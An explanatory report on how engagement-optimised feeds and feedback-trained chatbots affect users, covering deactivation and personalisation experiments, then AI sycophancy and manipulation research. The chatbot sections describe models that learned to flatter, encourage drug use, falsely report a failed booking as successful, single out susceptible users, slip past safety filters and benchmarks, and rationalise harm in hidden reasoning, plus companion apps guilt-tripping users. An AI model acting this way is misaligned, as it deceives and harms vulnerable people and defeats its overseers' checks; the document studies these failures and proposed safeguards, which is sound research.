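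In the experiment on phone use, people paid to cut down improved by 0.09 standard deviations on an overall measure of well-being. They mostly reported better concentration and less distraction. Changes in happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were too small to distinguish from chance. People in both experiments knew they were using social media less, and some may have reported feeling better because they expected to.

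The effects may be small partly because people who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other smartphone apps, and people who left Facebook spent most of it that way. The experiment therefore compared Instagram with the other apps on people's phones. If several apps harm mood in the same way, leaving one of them will show little of that harm.

### What changes when only the feed changes?

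People who leave a platform lose access to their friends, messages and photographs there, as well as the algorithm. A few researchers have instead asked people to keep the app but turn off personalisation.

*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) describes an experiment on Douyin that paid some people to switch off personalisation for four weeks and others to stop using the app. *For you vs. for everyone* (2025) followed 88 TikTok users through an ordinary week and then a week with a less personalised feed. Masciantonio and Gugushvili (2025), in *What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction*, used the option, required by European law, to turn off personalisation.

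| Personalisation turned off | People and duration | Effect on use | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douyin, *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* | Four weeks | Less use after the experiment ended | Better reported efficiency at work or study, worse opinion of Douyin |
| TikTok, *For you vs. for everyone* | 88 people, one week | Fewer and shorter visits | More self-control, less enjoyment |
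| TikTok in the EU, Masciantonio and Gugushvili | 612 people, two weeks | Less problematic use | No measurable effect on mental health or political hostility |

All three experiments suggest that personalisation causes heavier or less controlled use. Participants still had an endless stream of videos, so the change in their behaviour came from the choice of videos, not from the scrolling. The study of 88 people is the weakest because it had no separate control group, so participants might have used TikTok less in the second week for other reasons.

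Personalisation can weaken people's control over their time while also giving them something they like. Masciantonio and Gugushvili found no effect on mental health over two weeks, and the people who gave up Douyin entirely ended up with worse mental health than the control group. They may have lost an easy way to relax or something to talk about with friends. In a separate survey of 500 Americans, Masciantonio and Gugushvili found that people who thought TikTok adapted well to them also reported better moods. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the 88 users' loss of enjoyment.

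Gong and Li, in *The Impact of Algorithmic Recommendation on Time Preference*, report laboratory and field experiments in which turning off personalised short-video recommendations made young adults more patient. The recommendations made men substantially more impatient but had no effect on women, which the researchers attribute to men's taste for highly stimulating videos. Patience affects saving and studying, among other things. If the effect lasts, it is closer to the change in preferences that worried Russell than a few extra minutes of viewing would be.

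Platforms could also interrupt scrolling without changing the feed. *Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) tested this for a week with 104 people on four short-video platforms. It compared an ordinary pop-up message with two interruptions that grew stronger as people scrolled, one using changes to the picture and the other using vibration. For very impulsive people, the plain pop-up worked best by a wide margin. The study compared kinds of interruption, so it doesn't measure how much infinite scrolling contributes to overuse.

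### What have companies found in their own research?

Companies can see what each person looks at, which outsiders usually can't, so their internal studies matter even when the methods are ordinary.

In 2020, Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen on *Project Mercury*, a study of what happens when people leave Facebook for a week. The study became public through a lawsuit by American school districts. According to the filings, people who left felt less depressed, anxious and lonely and compared themselves less with others, and Meta then called off further work (Carrier Management, 2025). Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed (The National, *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*, 2025). The claim concerns Facebook, and Reuters corrected its original story to remove a reference to Instagram (Horwitz, 2025). The larger deactivation experiment,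 which is publicly available and included Meta researchers, found effects in the same direction.

Reuters' *Instagram shows more 'eating disorder adjacent' content to vulnerable teens* (2025) describes an internal Meta document on how often teenagers see posts that prominently show body parts, judge body types or relate to disordered eating. Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year and then sampled the posts they saw on Instagram over three months. Such posts made up 10.5 per cent of what was shown to the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, against 3.3 per cent for the others, according to the Oman Observer.

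Posts that Meta classed as adult themes, risky behaviour, violence or suffering made up 27 per cent of what the same group saw, nearly twice the share among other teenagers. According to Duan's Chinese-language summary of the document, the Meta researchers warned that the study shows only a correlation and that some of the teenagers may have looked for such posts. Meta's spokesman said the research showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences and making the platform safer.

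This pattern has at least two possible explanations. A teenager who already feels bad may seek out such posts, or may pause on one and then be shown more by a system that counts the pause as interest. Both could be true of the same person, and a survey combined with a sample of posts cannot distinguish between them. The study does show that the teenagers most likely to be hurt by this material were getting the most of it.

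Older slides from Facebook attracted more attention but are weaker evidence. In one of them, the company's researchers wrote, "We make body image issues worse for one-in-three teen girls". According to DIGIT, a later presentation gave a narrower version of this claim, that 32 per cent of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they felt bad about their bodies. Before publishing the slides, Facebook added notes saying that the results rest on participants' own impressions and cannot support claims about cause. The company had an interest in saying so, but it is right about the method, because people are often poor judges of what has changed their mood.

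Outsiders have fewer ways to check what minors see. AP's *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises* (2025) reported that Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee, and four nonprofit groups reviewed Instagram's protections for teenagers and called them "woefully ineffective". Test accounts like those that researchers used to study political videos could show what a platform offers a new teenage user. But these accounts would miss how the feeds of vulnerable teenagers, such as those worried about their body image, differ from other teenagers' feeds, unless the researchers copied real teenagers' viewing histories.

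For boys, the usual concern is the manosphere, a loose network of influencers and communities that promote misogyny. The Straits Times' *The algorithms powering our social feeds* cites research by the men's health charity Movember, which found that social media led young men from posts about sport and exercise to violent, extreme material, whether they wanted it or not. In a survey of more than 2,600 Australian teachers, 70 per cent said they had at least occasionally seen such influencers affect students' attitudes, though teachers can't see how students came across the videos.

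### Does social media explain young people's distress?

Young people's mental health has worsened as smartphones and social media have spread. One index of their emotional state fell by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022, according to Allcott and colleagues' paper on deactivation. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge are among those who think social media is partly responsible. Others, including the psychologist Candice Odgers, dispute that interpretation of the evidence.

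Haidt's side can point to the timing and to an unusually good natural experiment. Facebook reached American colleges at different times in 2004 and 2005, so Braghieri, Levy and Makarin could compare students who had it with students who did not yet have it. They found that its arrival worsened students' mental health. The deactivation experiments also found that people feel slightly better without Facebook. The exploratory analysis suggests that the benefit of leaving Instagram was concentrated among women aged 18 to 24, the group closest in age to the teenage girls researchers worry about most.

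The sceptics' best evidence is that the effects are small. The improvement from leaving Instagram is about a ninth of the decline in young people's emotional state, though the two figures come from different measures. Most other studies are correlational, and the correlations could arise because unhappy people spend more time online. When Allcott and colleagues applied correlational methods to their own data, the results differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions. This weakens both the correlational studies that find large harms and those that find none.

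The effect on teenagers could still be larger than the experiments found. Both American experiments excluded anyone under 18. They also took individuals off a network that everyone else kept using. A girl who quits Instagram by herself may miss her friends' plans and jokes, while classmates who all quit together might see more of each other. If social media has made young people unhappy by changing how they spend time with each other, experiments on individuals would miss much of the harm. They would also miss some of the benefit to teenagers whose friends are mostly online.

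There is therefore fairly good evidence that Facebook harms adults slightly on average, and it is plausible that Instagram does too, by a smaller amount. The experiments fall well short of showing that social media caused most of the decline among teenagers, though none of them could rule it out. *The impact of algorithm and digital addiction on human capital accumulation*, a trial registered by Gong (2025), should help a little. It aims to follow about 900 undergraduates for four weeks before their exams and use university records of grades, attendance and mental health, so it will rely less on self-reports.

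Age may matter less than temperament or circumstances for some harms. In the experiment on phone use, self-control problems were about as large for participants under 30 as for the whole sample. Leaving Facebook most helped people over 35, undecided voters and people without a college degree. The researchers did not plan these comparisons in advance, and comparing many groups will produce some differences by chance.

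### How much of the harm comes from ranking?

Facebook had no news feed when it reached the campuses in the college study, so ranking cannot explain the harm it did there. Students might have been harmed by seeing other students' profiles and comparing their own lives with them. A chronological feed of friends' holiday photographs would presumably cause the same harm.

Ranking has a clearer effect on how long people stay. Switching Facebook users to a chronological feed cut their time there by about a fifth, and Gauthier and colleagues found that turning on X's ranked feed raised engagement. The sleep-reminder campaign in China helps isolate the effect of ranking because the platform changed nothing else. Treated and untreated users both saw an endless series of full-screen videos that replayed if nobody swiped, but boosting one kind of clip raised late-night use. Luo and colleagues report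 that a typical user of that app receives about 400 videos a day and spends 1.8 hours on it.

Feed ranking could plausibly harm mental health by keeping people up late. Teenagers who are online late tend to sleep less and worse, and poor sleep raises the risk of depression and irritability (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). A feed that is harder to put down late at night can therefore do harm even if every video in it is harmless, so lost sleep is not simply a rival explanation to the algorithm. A two-week study of mood might miss this harm, but a phone's clock could measure the lost sleep well.

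Engineers design the parts of an app to work together, and regulators have treated them that way. The European Commission's preliminary finding against TikTok in February 2026 named infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications alongside the recommender, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU urges TikTok to change 'addictive' design* (2026). An American court decision against Meta and Google a month later also concerned platform design. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that such features can't be judged apart from the content, because autoplay does little harm to someone who is glad to have seen the videos but a great deal to someone who would otherwise have stopped watching.

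None of these experiments compares a feed trained by RL with one trained another way. Whether training with a long horizon would help or hurt people with weak self-control depends partly on how often users who regret their use leave the platform.

In a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 people in six countries, reported by The Straits Times, only one in five said they would turn personalised recommendations off if they could. To the extent that a survey captures what people want on reflection, this counts against the idea that they stay only because they can't help it. But the respondents may never have tried the alternative, and their habits make the present feed feel normal. In the TikTok study, people with the less personalised feed enjoyed the app less and had more control over their use of it, but the researchers did not ask them to put a price on either.

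## What happens when chatbots are trained on their users' reactions?

A feed can only show Ruth videos that already exist, but a chatbot writes each reply after reading what she has just told it, so it can use whatever wording is most likely to please her. Its developer can also ask her directly whether she liked each reply, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company uses RL to train ChatGPT. The model writes replies to a prompt, the company rates them with a set of reward signals, and training makes the higher-rated replies more likely. The signals include accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. Each signal has a weight, like the predicted responses in a feed's ranking formula.

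Developers have usually paid annotators to rate chatbots' replies. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons companies might prefer ratings from users: they cost nothing, they reflect what keeps customers happy, and they could let a model adapt to each person. But a user may have told the chatbot a great deal about themselves, whereas it usually has no information about an annotator.

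### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Testing such training on real people would have been costly and perhaps unethical, so Williams and colleagues simulated the users with a language model. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already gone through safety training. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, who rated its replies. The team then trained it on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from individual examples marked good or bad and so suits thumbs-up data. They used the new version in the next round.

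The team chose four settings in which they expected trouble.

| Setting | What the simulated users reward | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for something harmful they want to do, such as taking drugs | Encourage them, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Hearing that the booking worked | Claim falsely that it had, or cast doubt on the trip |
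| Advice on trying something risky | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the dangers, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, behaved the same way. The simulated users rewarded these replies by design, so the experiment doesn't show how often real people would. Williams and colleagues argue that the problem matters even if only a few would. They tested this in the therapy setting by making most of the simulated users sensible.

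When only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model still learned to give it to them and behaved appropriately with everyone else. It identified the susceptible users from background information in the conversation, even when that information did not describe them as gullible.

Training on user ratings can teach a chatbot to give harmful replies even if only a small minority of users rate them highly, as an invented example shows. Suppose a sensible reply gets an average rating of 0.7 from ordinary users and 0.4 from susceptible ones, while a harmful reply gets 0.1 and 0.9. If 2 per cent of users are susceptible, a model that is always sensible averages 0.694 and one that is always harmful averages 0.116. A model that can tell the two groups apart and gives each the reply it rates higher averages 0.704. The company would hardly notice a gain of 0.01 over the always sensible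 model, but in conversations with susceptible users the harmful reply gets more than twice the rating of the sensible one, so training pushes the model towards it there.

Standard tests also missed the problem. Williams and colleagues ran public benchmarks for toxic language and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). Models trained on the 2 per cent mixture scored no worse than the original, and even models trained entirely on susceptible users often scored about the same.

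The team then tried two safeguards. Adding ordinary safety-training examples to each round, up to 75 per cent of the data, did little to reduce the harmful replies but improved the benchmark scores, which could give a company false confidence. The other safeguard used a separate language model to filter out harmful conversations before each round of training. It often helped, but none of the four versions was clearly the best. In the therapy and political settings, the model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that were not removed. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the false claims of success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

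Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a reliable check either. When Williams and colleagues let a trained model reason in text hidden from the user, it almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

The conversations had only one or two turns. When Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much. A chatbot can get approval immediately by telling people what they want to hear, so it can learn to exploit them even if it is trained only on immediate reactions. The simulated news recommender, by contrast, needed a long horizon to gain from polarising its users. Only the risky-advice setting involved anything like user tampering, because the chatbot's reply changed what the user did next and so affected later ratings. The researchers call that setting unrealistic.

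The paper included no real users, but it cites a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people checking their answers to factual and coding questions.

### The flattering version of ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

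The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and adjustments to how ChatGPT used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A small change in the weight given to users' ratings can change which reply training favours. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. The honest reply has the higher total as long as users' ratings carry less than about 43 per cent of the weight. Above that level, training starts to favour the flattering reply.

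OpenAI released the update after its standard tests looked good and the small number of users who tried the model in a live A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. The live test was a weak check on the training because both relied on what users liked in the moment.

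By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. That night it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's update is the clearest public case of a company linking a change for the worse in a widely used chatbot to training on its users' ratings. The evidence that the ratings caused the change is incomplete, since OpenAI said only that they had "likely" amplified it and did not publish a test of their effect alone. The flattery was obvious enough for OpenAI to recognise within days, but the company might have taken much longer to notice if the update had encouraged only a few vulnerable people, as the simulated model did.

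### What flattery does to people's judgement

GPT-4o was an extreme case of a common tendency. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases on average. It also tested the models on 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Among replies that took a clear side, 47 per cent endorsed the act, though the typical model took a clear side on only about a fifth of the statements.

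In one of three experiments, 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned them to a version that endorsed their actions or one that did not. After eight turns, people who had talked to the endorsing version rated themselves 25 per cent more "in the right" than the others did and were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9 per cent better and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again.

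When participants wrote to the other person in a dispute, half apologised or admitted fault after flattering advice, compared with three-quarters after non-flattering advice. Neither using a warmer tone nor labelling the advice as coming from a human significantly changed people's judgements of who was right.

The comparison probably exaggerates the harm of flattery, because the other chatbot disapproved of what people had done, and some of the gap may come from this criticism making people more contrite. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used a neutral chatbot for comparison, which set out several points of view without taking sides. Over three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal problems every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot.

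At the end, people in the flattering group rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group, although both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The flattering group had also become almost as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family. These effects were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the researchers had classed the satisfaction measure as exploratory. But they appeared after only three weeks with a chatbot that kept no memory of earlier conversations.

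Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 other people talk to all three chatbots without labels. Of these, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. People who preferred the challenging version were more likely to say it gave objective advice. A developer that trained on these choices would therefore produce a more flattering chatbot, even though the users had tried the alternatives.

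### Attachment and companion apps

A chatbot can be warm and seek a close relationship without flattering the user or agreeing with everything. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a model sought a relationship. They used a *steering vector*, a pattern of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to push its replies in a chosen direction. At full strength, the model joked, expressed feelings and showed an interest in the relationship. With the vector reversed, it was cold and formal. The team assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five strengths, and each person talked to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

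At first, people found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points out of 100, but by the twentieth conversation the gap was only 4 points. Attachment to the warm versions lasted. On average over the month, people who used them felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended than people who used the cold ones, and this gap widened over the weeks. By the end, they were also 5.8 points keener to seek AI companionship in future. The warm versions briefly improved their mood but brought no measurable gain in emotional or social health.

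Kirk and colleagues classed 23 per cent of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning that they came to like the model less but want it more. For every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, about one more person fell into this group. The label is less clinical than it sounds, because the team sorted people by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell over the month, and some would have landed in the group by chance.

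Moderate warmth produced the most attachment, and the warmest version put some people off. The typical model released in 2025 was a little over half as warm as the version people found most appealing, and models were getting warmer.

These results suggest that the value of the usual advice to reward long-term outcomes may depend on which outcome is measured. A developer that relied on first impressions would overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot a month later. Using later ratings would correct this mistake, but using return visits might not, because the warm versions left people wanting more AI companionship even as they came to like those versions less.

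*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The 981 participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and were randomly assigned to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to different topics of conversation. Heavier users ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people. But participants decided how much to use it, and lonely people may talk to it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

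Reports of the trial differ on whether the assigned versions mattered. The 2025 paper found slightly less loneliness and dependence with the voice versions after adjusting for time spent. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises the same trial as finding no significant effect of the assigned conditions. The adjustment is also questionable because the versions affected how long people talked, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the expressive voice.

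Companion apps, which offer characters to talk to as friends, partners or mentors, attract people who already want a relationship. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of one such app, Character.AI, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it more intensively at the start were more likely to be using it for companionship and confiding in it a year later. Those who kept up heavy use reported lower well-being and less time with other people in person, and the reduced time with others accounted for much of the lower well-being.

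The links were weak. Intensive use at the start was associated with continued use, and through it with well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. Later chatbot use, time with others and well-being were all measured in the same survey, so the study cannot show whether the app displaced friends or people turned to it after losing touch with them. Nearly two-thirds of the original group did not answer the second survey, and the results could be skewed if some of them dropped out because the app had hurt them or because they no longer needed it.

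Trials of shorter use look less worrying. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial that assigned 183 people to chat daily with an AI companion or play word games for 21 days. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. The same review describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which used emotional pressure when users tried to say goodbye, such as making them feel guilty for leaving. In an experiment with the general public, these tactics increased engagement. The audit does not establish whether the companies wrote such messages by hand, instructed a model to produce them, or trained a model by RL to prolong conversations, any of which would have the same effect.

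Severe cases are a small share of users but still numerous. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) reports OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it in a given week. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* gives a total of more than 800 million weekly users, which makes that about 1.2 million people. The estimate counts people whose messages show attachment, whatever caused it. The share is well below the 2 per cent that was enough for targeting in the simulation, though Williams and colleagues saw little sign of the effect weakening as they made the group smaller.

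### What OpenAI says it measures

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it does not judge success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also said that ChatGPT would start suggesting breaks during long sessions. But OpenAI does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes returning as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Kuaishou makes the same assumption about its video feed, and Kirk's trial gives a reason to doubt it for chatbots. OpenAI was describing how it measures success, and did not say whether return visits enter the training reward.

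After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when live tests look good. It has since added tests for "emotional reliance", which use language models to check whether replies encourage unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. By August 2026, when OpenAI reported on GPT-5.6, its main safety tests used conversations representative of difficult cases from real use, chosen because earlier models had handled them badly.

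Tests drawn from real use are closer than public benchmarks to what Williams and colleagues recommend, because a model may behave badly only with users like those in its training. These tests still depend on the company finding the right conversations and using graders that can recognise subtle manipulation. In the simulation, language-model judges detected open encouragement of drug use but often missed the nudges away from booking a trip.

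OpenAI also told Axios that warmth and sycophancy come from different behaviours, which it can train and test separately. The experiments partly support this, since Cheng and colleagues found that flattery influenced people's judgements equally whether the tone was friendly or neutral. But removing flattery would not deal with attachment, which Kirk and colleagues produced by varying warmth.

### How far the comparison with feeds goes

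Feeds and chatbots both learn from imperfect rewards, since a thumbs-up or a minute of viewing records only how someone reacted at the time. But a chatbot can write a message in seconds reassuring a user that she was right to quarrel with her sister, while a feed can reassure her only if a suitable video already exists.

A chatbot can also act on a user's behalf and misreport what it did, as in the booking experiment. A video recommender has much less opportunity for this kind of deception, because Ruth can see what it has put on the screen. Training on approval is therefore riskier for chatbots that carry out tasks than for those that only talk, at least where users can't easily check the result. Where users can check it, chatbots have an advantage over video recommenders, because developers can reward success at the task instead of approval. For example, a user who asks for help with a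 spreadsheet can tell whether the formula works. Someone who opens a video feed has usually set no task, so the company has little besides the person's behaviour to learn from.

Outsiders can also study chatbots more easily than YouTube's recommendations. Cheng and colleagues put the same questions to 11 models and compared the answers, whereas researchers who audit YouTube need accounts with realistic viewing histories. This advantage shrinks as chatbots remember more about each user, because a researcher's test question will no longer get the same answer as a long-standing user's.

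## How can unwanted influence be recognised, measured and limited?

A chatbot that encourages someone to take drugs has clearly done harm, but most influence is harder to judge. If a video app recommends a concert film that gives a viewer a love of jazz, the app has changed her tastes, but a friend who lent her a record could have done the same. A ban on systems that change people would rule out every recommender, so anyone who wants to limit these systems first has to say which changes are wrong.

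### What makes influence wrong?

Carroll, Chan and colleagues reviewed definitions of manipulation and organised them around four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. All four are hard to apply to a feed.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. Researchers can look for such an incentive with a causal diagram like Kasirzadeh and Evans's. But a system may never act on its incentive, and it can change people without having one, as random recommendations did in Krueger's simulated news service.

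Intent separates systems that reliably act on an incentive from those that influence people by accident. Carroll, Chan and colleagues attribute intent to a system if its behaviour makes sense as the result of planning towards its objective. *Discovering Agents* (2022) uses a related test of whether the system would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. Researchers can apply this test only in a simulation, as with Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploiting user tampering, and many RL systems contain no explicit plan that an engineer could read. But if a definition of manipulation leaves out intent, a system trying out random items would count as manipulative whenever one of them happened to do harm.

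Influence is *covert* to the extent that people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. When people know about the influence, it is persuasion if they accept it and closer to coercion if they reject it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert, since people cannot consent to an influence they don't notice, and may fail to resist it. However, hardly anyone understands how a feed ranks its videos, so by a strict standard nearly every feed is covert. Asking users whether an app has changed them doesn't help much, because they may not know and the question may prompt them to say yes.

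*Harm* seems the most important criterion, but measuring it requires a comparison with how the person would have fared otherwise. Their earlier state is a poor baseline, since people change anyway and often for the better, for instance by following the news. Someone also has to decide which changes are bad, and any answer about political opinions will be disputed. Even clearly useful influence can bypass a person's judgement. For example, making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, partly because people don't get round to opting out.

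Some researchers avoid this judgement by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. By that definition, software that chooses the order of maths exercises to help pupils learn would count as manipulation, because its whole purpose is to change what pupils believe.

These criteria apply to one person at a time, but a platform's largest effects may appear only across a population. Suppose a feed makes each of 10 million undecided voters half a percentage point more likely to choose a particular candidate. Hardly any would notice, and few would have much to complain about individually, but the feed would shift about 50,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. The objection here is that a few people at one company hold this much power over everyone else. Individual consent does not resolve this, because a voter who stops using the platform still lives under the government the others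 elected.

The weakness of this argument is that it sets no limit for any particular system. Newspapers and broadcasters also have power over elections, and public health campaigns rely on the same arithmetic to get more people vaccinated. The argument is therefore more relevant to who should control a platform than to how an engineer should test a recommender.

### A budget for changing people

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a numerical limit, which they call *bounded influence*. It compares a person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline policy. The distance between the two must never exceed a cap, and the distances added up over time must stay within a budget:

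distance at each step ≤ δ, and the sum of all distances ≤ B

For example, suppose Ruth's interest in celebrity gossip would stay at 20 out of 100 under the baseline, and the app raises it to 24 and keeps it there. The distance is 4 every week. With a cap of 5 and a budget of 40, the app stays under the cap but uses up its budget in ten weeks. Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but their formula limits only the distance from the baseline, so the app could raise Ruth's interest by all 4 points in one evening.

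They leave the baseline, the measure of distance and the limits for others to choose. The baseline is the hardest to choose. It might be minimal intervention for some systems and a human tutor for educational software. They accept that a baseline of no intervention fails when someone's preferences are already harmful, as in addiction. An app that helped a compulsive gambler to stop would soon exceed its limit on changing preferences. Averages can also hide change. A feed that pushed left-wing users further left and right-wing users further right by the same amount would leave the average across all users unchanged.

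Another of their constraints is that people should still endorse what happened to them when they look back at the end. This would allow the gambler's app. It would also allow the recommender that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, since by then Bob likes the videos that converted him.

### Estimating how a feed changes its users

Limiting influence requires estimating how a policy would change people, preferably before the company releases it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed a way to make this estimate from the records that platforms already keep.

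They first train a neural network on what each user was shown and chose. The network uses Ruth's history to estimate how likely she is to have each possible set of tastes. A *choice model*, which the researchers specify in advance, then predicts her choices from those tastes, assuming that the better an item matches them, the more likely she is to pick it. Training adjusts the network until the predicted choices fit the recorded ones. The logs don't directly record Ruth's tastes, so the network can infer them only through the choice model.

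To test a new policy, the researchers let it make a recommendation to the simulated Ruth, draw her choice from the model, add both to her history and repeat. Many such runs show where her tastes are likely to go. An extension of the method works backwards from her later choices to estimate her original tastes, then simulates how they would have developed under a different policy from the start. For long-standing users, a forecast that starts from today would miss changes that have already happened.

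Carroll, Dragan and colleagues do not try to define bad changes. They name a few changes that they are fairly willing to trust, called *safe shifts*, and treat large departures from them as a warning. One safe shift is no change at all. The other is the change that would occur if the person received random recommendations, which stands in for having no recommender. They then train the recommender to maximise the expected total of

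r(current tastes) + ν₁ × r(original tastes) + ν₂ × r(tastes under random recommendations)

where r is how engaging the chosen item is to someone with those tastes, and ν₁ and ν₂ set the weight of the two safe shifts. Suppose both weights are 1. A gossip clip scores 0.9 with Ruth's current tastes, 0.1 with her original ones and 0.3 with those she would have developed under random recommendations, for a total of 1.3. A documentary that scores 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 totals 2.0, so the system prefers it. Content that Ruth enjoys only because the feed changed her is worth less to this system than to an ordinary one.

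The researchers tested the method on simulated users because they could not know real users' true tastes. They represented each taste as a direction on a circle and started everyone near 130 degrees. Users shifted towards tastes that they expected the recommendations to satisfy, a rule adapted from an economic theory of how people choose their own preferences. Users with tastes near 80 or 270 degrees chose less randomly, which made them easier to engage, so a recommender could gain by moving people there. The table shows the average totals, with both weights set to 1.

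| Policy | Engagement | Score with original tastes | Score with tastes under random recommendations | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, new objective | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| RL, new objective | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Ordinary RL earned 31 per cent more engagement than the myopic policy. But users would have got almost no value from the items they chose if they had kept their original tastes, and would have disliked those items if their tastes had developed under random recommendations. RL with the new objective kept users' tastes much closer to both of these safe baselines.

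The new objective trained the system to raise the combined score, so the increase from 6.33 to 16.05 shows that the training worked, but not that users were better off. Engagement was 30 per cent lower than with ordinary RL, and also lower than with the ordinary myopic policy. The researchers call this a slight loss, but companies run live tests to gain fractions of a per cent, and few would accept a drop anywhere near this large.

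A real company would not know its users' true tastes, so the team repeated the test with the learned model in place of the simulated users. RL trained on the learned model with the new objective scored 15.52 when the team checked it against the true tastes, almost as high as before. The learned model ranked the policies in the right order, but it overestimated the worst one, ordinary RL, giving it a combined score of 7.17 when the true score was 3.36.

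Carroll, Dragan and colleagues chose an environment in which RL would act on its incentive to change people, and they note that not all real settings will be like this. Their results therefore show that the method can detect and reduce such behaviour where it exists, but not how common it is. Real users also change for reasons the simulation left out, such as new beliefs about the world, and learning those patterns might take far more varied data. The method depends on the choice model too, although it may be possible to spot a poor model because it predicts people's recorded choices badly.

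The baselines are also debatable. Random recommendations reflect the catalogue, so if creators mostly upload gossip, a drift towards gossip counts as natural. If one well-chosen film gives Ruth a lasting love of jazz, the method penalises that change too.

### Removing the reason to change people

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's *path-specific objectives* aim to remove the incentive for unwanted influence. They apply to *delicate* parts of the world, meaning those that deliberate action can easily harm and that nobody can write a good reward for. Political beliefs are an example, since it might be unethical for a company even to rank them from better to worse.

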